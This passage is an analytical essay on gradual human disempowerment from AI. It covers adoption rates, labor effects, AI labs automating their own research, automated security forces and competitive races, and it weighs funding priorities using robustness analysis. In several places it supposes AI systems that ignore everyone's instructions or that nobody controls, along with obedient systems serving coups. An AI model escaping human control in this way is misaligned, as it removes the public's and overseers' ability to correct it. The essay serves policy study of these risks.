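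If use keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031. If it instead grows by a constant percentage each month, half will use it in 2029. Either would be far faster than electricity, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. David's figure for factories is the share of power that came from electric motors, whereas the Census counts a firm as a user even if it only uses a chatbot to draft letters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

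AI use also varies widely by firm size and sector. The 18 percent of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 employed about 32 percent of workers, because large firms use AI more. Your AI Reference's *Census Data Shows AI Adoption Gap Between Large and Small U.S. Firms* (2026) gives adoption rates of 39.7 percent in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance. Workers often use AI before their employers adopt it. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

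*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent saw any effect on their organization's earnings, about the same as a year before. The few organizations that gained most had redesigned how they worked, as David's factory owners eventually did. The weak effect on earnings is more striking because nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organizations that regularly used AI, which is far from typical of American firms.

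### Jobs so far

Evidence on employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford reported in an August 2026 update to their research that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 2 percent.

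Both studies can be right. The Danish records end in 2024, before companies had AI that could carry out long tasks. An employer can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Industries exposed to AI may also have hired fewer young people for other reasons. Employers have overestimated the effect. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce their workforce was about double the share who reported a reduction a year later.

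Most workers therefore still have whatever bargaining power they had before. Beginners, who have the least, may be losing theirs first. If the decline continues, there could also be fewer experienced people in ten years to do the supervising that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Why AI companies may move faster

AI developers can avoid much of what slows AI adoption at other firms. They can use a new model before releasing it, and their staff already know how such models behave. Much of their work is programming, where a test can often show within minutes whether code works, and most mistakes are easy to undo. They also compete on research speed, so they have a strong reason to reorganize their work around these models.

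Anthropic's own figures suggest this is happening. *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

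Independent evidence is more limited. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says it has become harder to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because many now run several AI agents at once. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

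Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would still face limits outside the laboratory. A better model can't by itself make a hospital run its trials faster or a legislature change a law. This is a good reason to doubt that faster research would transform the whole economy at once. But faster research could shorten the time between generations of AI, leaving regulators to write rules for systems that developers have already replaced.

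### Adoption where power lies

A defender of the disempowerment argument can accept that AI spreads slowly on average but argue that it only has to spread quickly in a few decisive places, such as AI research, finance and the security forces. Suppose soldiers and police make up 2 percent of a country's workers. If the government replaced all of them with machines, the share of workers replaced by AI would rise by only 2 percentage points, but people would lose the protection they get from soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

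Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession about misuse, writing that an attacker doesn't have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption." Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. So their case for slow diffusion doesn't cover military use, where fast adoption might be most dangerous. Armies may also adopt AI slowly, since they buy equipment slowly and officers may resist losing their commands, but that needs separate evidence.

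Adoption of AI is higher in finance than in the average industry, and automation has caused trouble there before. Many people think automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. Regulators responded with new automatic halts to trading. Losses were visible within minutes, which made a quick response easier. If AI gradually took over decisions about who gets credit, there might be no sudden loss to prompt a response.

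The reply about decisive places works better for coups than for gradual disempowerment. A small group with automated forces could seize power while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. But a government with automated police would still need taxpayers, and the broader loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires widespread adoption. That loss could also happen slowly, so even decades of diffusion would not rule it out, though they would give people more time to respond.

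### What pace would be too fast

Whether past adjustment is a useful guide depends on how quickly AI replaces human decision-makers compared with how quickly society responds. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first of its postponed high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, more than six years later. If AI took over most of the important decisions in a sector within about five years, even a government that began to act at the start would probably be too late. If it took twenty years or more, the history of factory laws and unions would be a reasonable guide.

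By this standard, most of the economy is still within the range of past experience, because firms are using AI to assist workers much more often than to replace them. AI research may already be outside that range. If independent raters confirmed the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and other developers reported something similar, the change would be too fast for any legislature to keep up with. In finance, the warning sign would be if, within a few years, most large banks let AI approve loans or move money without a person's consent.

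Security forces need a stricter test, because earlier cases could stop applying to them well before machines did most of their work. The relevant number is how many people would have to cooperate for a government to break up a large protest. If it fell from thousands to a few dozen, past cases of armies changing sides would no longer be reassuring, even if the change had taken thirty years. The Census survey wouldn't show this drop, because it covers businesses, not police departments.

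## Which priorities stay fixed and which move

Nobody yet knows whether institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed, or how soon AI will take over the work of police forces and ministries. Foundations, governments and researchers still have to decide what to work on now, and they can make some of these decisions by finding out which measures are worth taking whatever the answers are.

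### Results that survive a change of model

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) dealt with a similar difficulty in ecology. A faithful model of several species evolving together might have needed a hundred equations that no computer of the time could solve. Ecologists had to simplify, and then they couldn't be sure whether a result reflected nature or the simplification. Levins proposed building several models that simplified in different ways and trusting the results they had in common. He called these results robust and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The method is now known as robustness analysis.

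One of his examples is the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with only two kinds of environment, another with a continuous range of them, and a third that explicitly included genetics. He was much more cautious about the claim that species able to multiply quickly have smaller average populations. That claim follows from a standard equation for population growth, but adding one term for predators can reverse it.

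Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, used probability to explain why it helps to reach a conclusion in several ways. If an argument has six steps and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only about a 53 percent chance of being sound. But if three independent arguments support the same conclusion, all three will fail only 12.5 percent of the time, even if each is as likely to fail as to succeed.

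The gradual disempowerment argument has six claims, but *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* holds that the conclusion doesn't need all of them. The paper gives little weight to the link between taxes and representation, for instance, and more to people's ability to rebel or stop working. If that is right, the doubts that oil research raises about taxes weaken the conclusion less than they would if it depended on all six claims.

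Separate arguments help only if they don't share a mistake. Wimsatt gives the example of group selection, the idea that evolution can favor traits because they help a whole group survive. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection among individuals. He went on to identify five unrealistic assumptions in the models. Each assumption made group selection look weaker than it was, and every model included at least three of them.

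Some philosophers object to robustness analysis itself. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, discusses Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober's criticism that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. Scientists usually use the method when they know all their models are false. Weisberg replies that a robust result is a conditional claim that a certain cause will have a certain effect if nothing interferes, and that someone still has to check whether the cause is present. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, is more doubtful and argues that a leading account of why agreement counts as evidence fails when the models contradict one another.

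Someone choosing priorities is in a better position than Levins was. In a given country, either institutions can outlast the government's need for people or they can't, so one of these assumptions must be true. A measure worth taking under both assumptions is therefore worth taking. The remaining risk is a shared mistake, which *Derivational Robustness and Independence* also identifies as a way for a robust result to be false. Both assumptions are usually discussed as if AI will become able to replace people in at least some positions of power. If it won't, many of the priorities below matter less.

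### Eight priorities compared

The table compares eight priorities under three assumptions. The first column uses the strict form of the dependence argument, in which institutions stop serving people they no longer need. The last column covers the case where AI spreads slowly, which could happen whether or not institutions can keep serving people they no longer need.

| Priority | If the dependence argument is right | If institutions can outlast dependence | If AI spreads slowly |
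|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning individual systems | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Measuring human influence | Holds, to show when leverage is running out | Holds, to show which institutions are weakening | Holds, but is less urgent |
| Slowing competitive races | Holds | Holds | Holds for AI research and armed forces, weaker elsewhere |
| Limiting automated repression | Holds, and is most urgent | Holds | Holds, because police could automate early |
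| Reforming institutions early | Weak, because reforms may not last | Strong | Strong, with more time to do it |
| Supporting labor | Strong, but only for a while | Useful for winning lasting rights | Strong for decades |
| Building regulators | Useful for a while | Strong | Strong |
| Spreading ownership of AI income | Weak, because the state may not respect property | Strong | Useful, but less urgent |

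The entries are judgments, and someone who read the evidence differently would change a few of them. The top four priorities look fairly secure, though each needs some qualification.

Aligning individual systems remains a priority even for someone persuaded by the critics who want more work on institutions. Courts and unions can't do much about an AI system that ignores everyone's instructions, and the break-ins of 2026 happened while people still held nearly all the jobs. But the work on coups showed that a perfectly obedient system is dangerous when the wrong people control it, so alignment research stays a priority in every column only if it also teaches systems to refuse unlawful orders.

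Measurement takes fewer resources than the other priorities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. None of these would measure how many people a government needs to break up a protest, which may matter more.

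Several arguments support limits on automated repression. In the revolt model, rulers share power because they fear the crowd, and automated forces would remove that fear. If institutions survive for another reason, such as officers' unwillingness to help overthrow them, automated forces would remove that protection too. These two arguments aren't fully independent, because both assume that human soldiers and police would sometimes refuse orders, though they mostly obeyed when used against the Luddites. Kulveit and colleagues expect that automated security might reduce crime, so a government that adopted the limits would be asking voters to accept somewhat less safety now in return for protection they may never need.

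The other four priorities depend more on which assumption is true. If the dependence argument is right, a government that no longer needs its citizens can repeal the reforms, cut the regulator's funding and confiscate the shares. Kulveit and colleagues describe another weakness of ownership, drawn from a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and political power, but lost much of that power to industrial entrepreneurs. If people that powerful could not keep up with a change in technology, citizens with a few shares each are unlikely to do better. But the landowners generally kept their land when they lost power, so ownership might still keep people comfortable.

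Supporting labor is worthwhile in every scenario, but unions would have to ask for different things: training and pay if AI spreads slowly, laws and board seats if it spreads quickly and institutions can outlast dependence on human labor, and limits on automated policing if it spreads quickly and they can't.

Regulators are also more necessary than the table suggests, because an agreement to slow a race needs inspectors, and so does a limit on what the police may automate. Anyone who accepts the top four priorities has a reason to build some regulatory capacity, even if they doubt it will last.

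### Why competition matters on every view

The case for slowing competitive races depends least on why institutions have treated people well. It starts from rivalry among firms and states. Some grow by adopting whatever makes them richer or stronger, and the others copy them, fall behind or disappear. The group ends up with practices that bring wealth or power but may not be good for people, even if most of its members would have preferred something else.

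In an invented example, ten firms start at the same size. Nine keep people in charge and grow by 4 percent a year. The tenth hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10 percent a year. After 40 years, the tenth firm has just over half of the group's business, although none of the others has changed its policy. A modest advantage in growth has the same effect whenever it lasts long enough.

Allan Dafoe made a general version of this argument in 2015. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes, even though everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. This partly answers Jedlička's complaint that their scenario is technologically deterministic. People do decide whether to adopt a technology, but if those who adopt it gain ground on those who don't, the decision not to adopt it may not last.

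Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 article on states by MacInnes and co-authors, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." A technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives unequal states an advantage over more equal ones. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that competition brought about without anyone choosing it.

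Political scientists made similar arguments long before the current debate about AI. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, explained how states that ruled a fixed territory gained an advantage over other kinds of political organization. For example, they could standardize weights and measures, and states with this kind of economic order also tended to have a greater capacity to wage war. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of data and found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but not that the technologies did harm.

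If the dependence argument is right, competition between states used to protect people. A state with healthy, educated and reasonably loyal citizens could produce more and fight better than one without them, so rulers who neglected their people fell behind their rivals. Once machines can produce and fight, the same competition rewards rulers who spend on machines instead of people. Supporters of this view therefore have a reason to want less competition.

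Someone who thinks democratic institutions can survive after a state stops depending on its citizens should also want less military competition between states. A democracy might keep its courts and elections for generations out of conviction, as long as they didn't put it at too great a disadvantage. But if a rival gained a military advantage by letting AI make decisions without legislators or judges, the democracy's leaders would come under pressure to do the same and give up those institutions for the sake of national security.

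Slow adoption weakens the case without removing it, because AI companies and armies compete more directly than most offices and hospitals do.

The historical theory behind this argument is less settled than the argument's logic. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition tends to create larger but looser empires where states are few and far apart, and larger, more centralized states where they are crowded together. It also questions Tilly's idea that rulers extract more resources from their people because of foreign threats, since leaders have reasons to maximize their resources anyway. If so, rulers would still have domestic reasons to automate the police even if a treaty ended rivalry between countries, so limits on repression within states would still be needed.

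How the race slows down also matters. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage strong enough to keep a country safe even if it falls behind. The research on technology adoption also implies that adoption would slow if power became more concentrated. But if a world government stopped serving people, they would have no rival government to turn to. Coordination among several states looks safer, although it is harder to maintain.

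### When rivals held back

States have sometimes agreed to give up a military advantage. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships at a cost that worried all three. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The five countries limited the total tonnage of their battleships, scrapped many of them and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to build new ones for ten years. They later extended the pause to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired two years later.

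For about 14 years, then, the world's strongest navies built fewer of their most powerful ships than they could have. They still competed by building more cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could have. AI developers who agreed to limit the size of their models might similarly compete on everything the agreement left out.

This history is evidence against the claim that competition always wins, but it supports making coordination a priority. If nobody had ever managed to restrain a race, money spent on trying would probably be wasted. Dafoe's version of the argument allows for temporary restraint, and 14 years could be very valuable if governments used them to reform institutions.

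Battleships were a fairly easy case, however, because they took years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide, and only a few countries could afford them. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but an inspector can't tell from outside what the computers are doing. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that stopping people from using AI would be much harder than pausing its development, because every country, firm and person with access to a better tool has a reason to use it. That suggests seeking agreements about what developers build, and about a few visible uses such as armed police robots, before trying to restrain use across the whole economy.

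### When evidence should change a choice

The priorities that move depend on how likely someone thinks it is that institutions can outlast dependence. In a hypothetical case, a foundation can pay for one of two projects. Alignment work lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points whether or not institutions can outlast dependence. Institutional work lowers it by 4 points if they can, and by only 1 point if they can't.

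If p is the probability that they can, the expected benefit of institutional work is

$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

This is greater than 2 when p is greater than one third.

| Probability that institutions can outlast dependence | Benefit of alignment work | Expected benefit of institutional work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.3 | Alignment |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 | Alignment |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.9 | Alignment |
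| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Institutions |

Suppose a historical study raises the foundation's estimate of the probability that institutions can outlast dependence. An increase from 0.1 to 0.25 doesn't change the grant, but an increase from 0.3 to 0.5 does. The first increase requires stronger evidence, even though it doesn't affect the decision. It takes a finding that is three times as likely if institutions can outlast dependence as if they can't, compared with about 2.3 times for the second.

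The foundation can also work out in advance how much it would gain from a definite answer. If it puts the probability of a yes at 0.3, it has a 30 percent chance of switching to institutional work and gaining 2 extra points, so the answer is worth 0.6 points on average. At 0.1, the answer is worth 0.2 points. Real studies are worth less because they leave some doubt. Because this value depends on the starting probability, a researcher who is nearly sure that institutions can't outlast dependence and one who is undecided can reasonably disagree about how much political science to read, even if they agree about what it says.

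The probability may differ between countries. Research on oil states suggests that established democracies withstand a windfall better than authoritarian governments do, so a foundation might prefer institutional work in one country and alignment work in another.

### What the example leaves out

The threshold of one third depends on the numbers I chose for the benefits.

If alignment work lowered the risk by 3 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to two thirds, and at 1.5 points it would fall to one sixth, so the threshold is not robust by Levins's standard. A conditional claim of the kind Weisberg describes is robust. If institutional work beats alignment work under one assumption and loses to it under the other, the choice switches at some probability, and evidence matters most to people whose estimates are close to that probability.

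The example also leaves out diminishing returns, which make the choice less all-or-nothing. The first million dollars in a neglected field usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose each project's first million brings the benefits above, and every further million brings half as much as the one before. A foundation with two million dollars and a probability of 0.1 would get 3 points by spending it all on alignment, but 3.3 by giving one million to each project. At 0.5 it should also split the money equally. With three million, it should give the extra million to alignment if the probability is below one third and to institutions if it is above. The evidence now affects where a third of the money goes instead of all of it.

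The two projects may also depend on each other. Well-aligned AI gives people little protection if it serves a government that has stopped caring about them, and a reformed court can't do much about systems that nobody controls. If so, the foundation has another reason to pay for both.

Timing can matter as much as probability. Workers and officials may have the leverage to win reforms for only a few more years, whereas some alignment research might be just as useful later. A foundation that slightly preferred alignment work could therefore be right to fund the institutional work first. It could also be right to fund alignment first if developers were about to release systems they didn't know how to control.

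Finally, people can't move between these fields as easily as money can. An engineer who is half as effective at institutional work would lower the risk by at most 2 points there, so she would have no reason to leave alignment research even if she were certain that institutions can outlast dependence. A political scientist who is half as effective at alignment work would lower the risk by 1 point there, and could do at least as well by staying with institutions, however likely they are to outlast dependence. New evidence about institutions should therefore matter much more to the plans of foundations and students who haven't yet specialized than to those of people established in either field.
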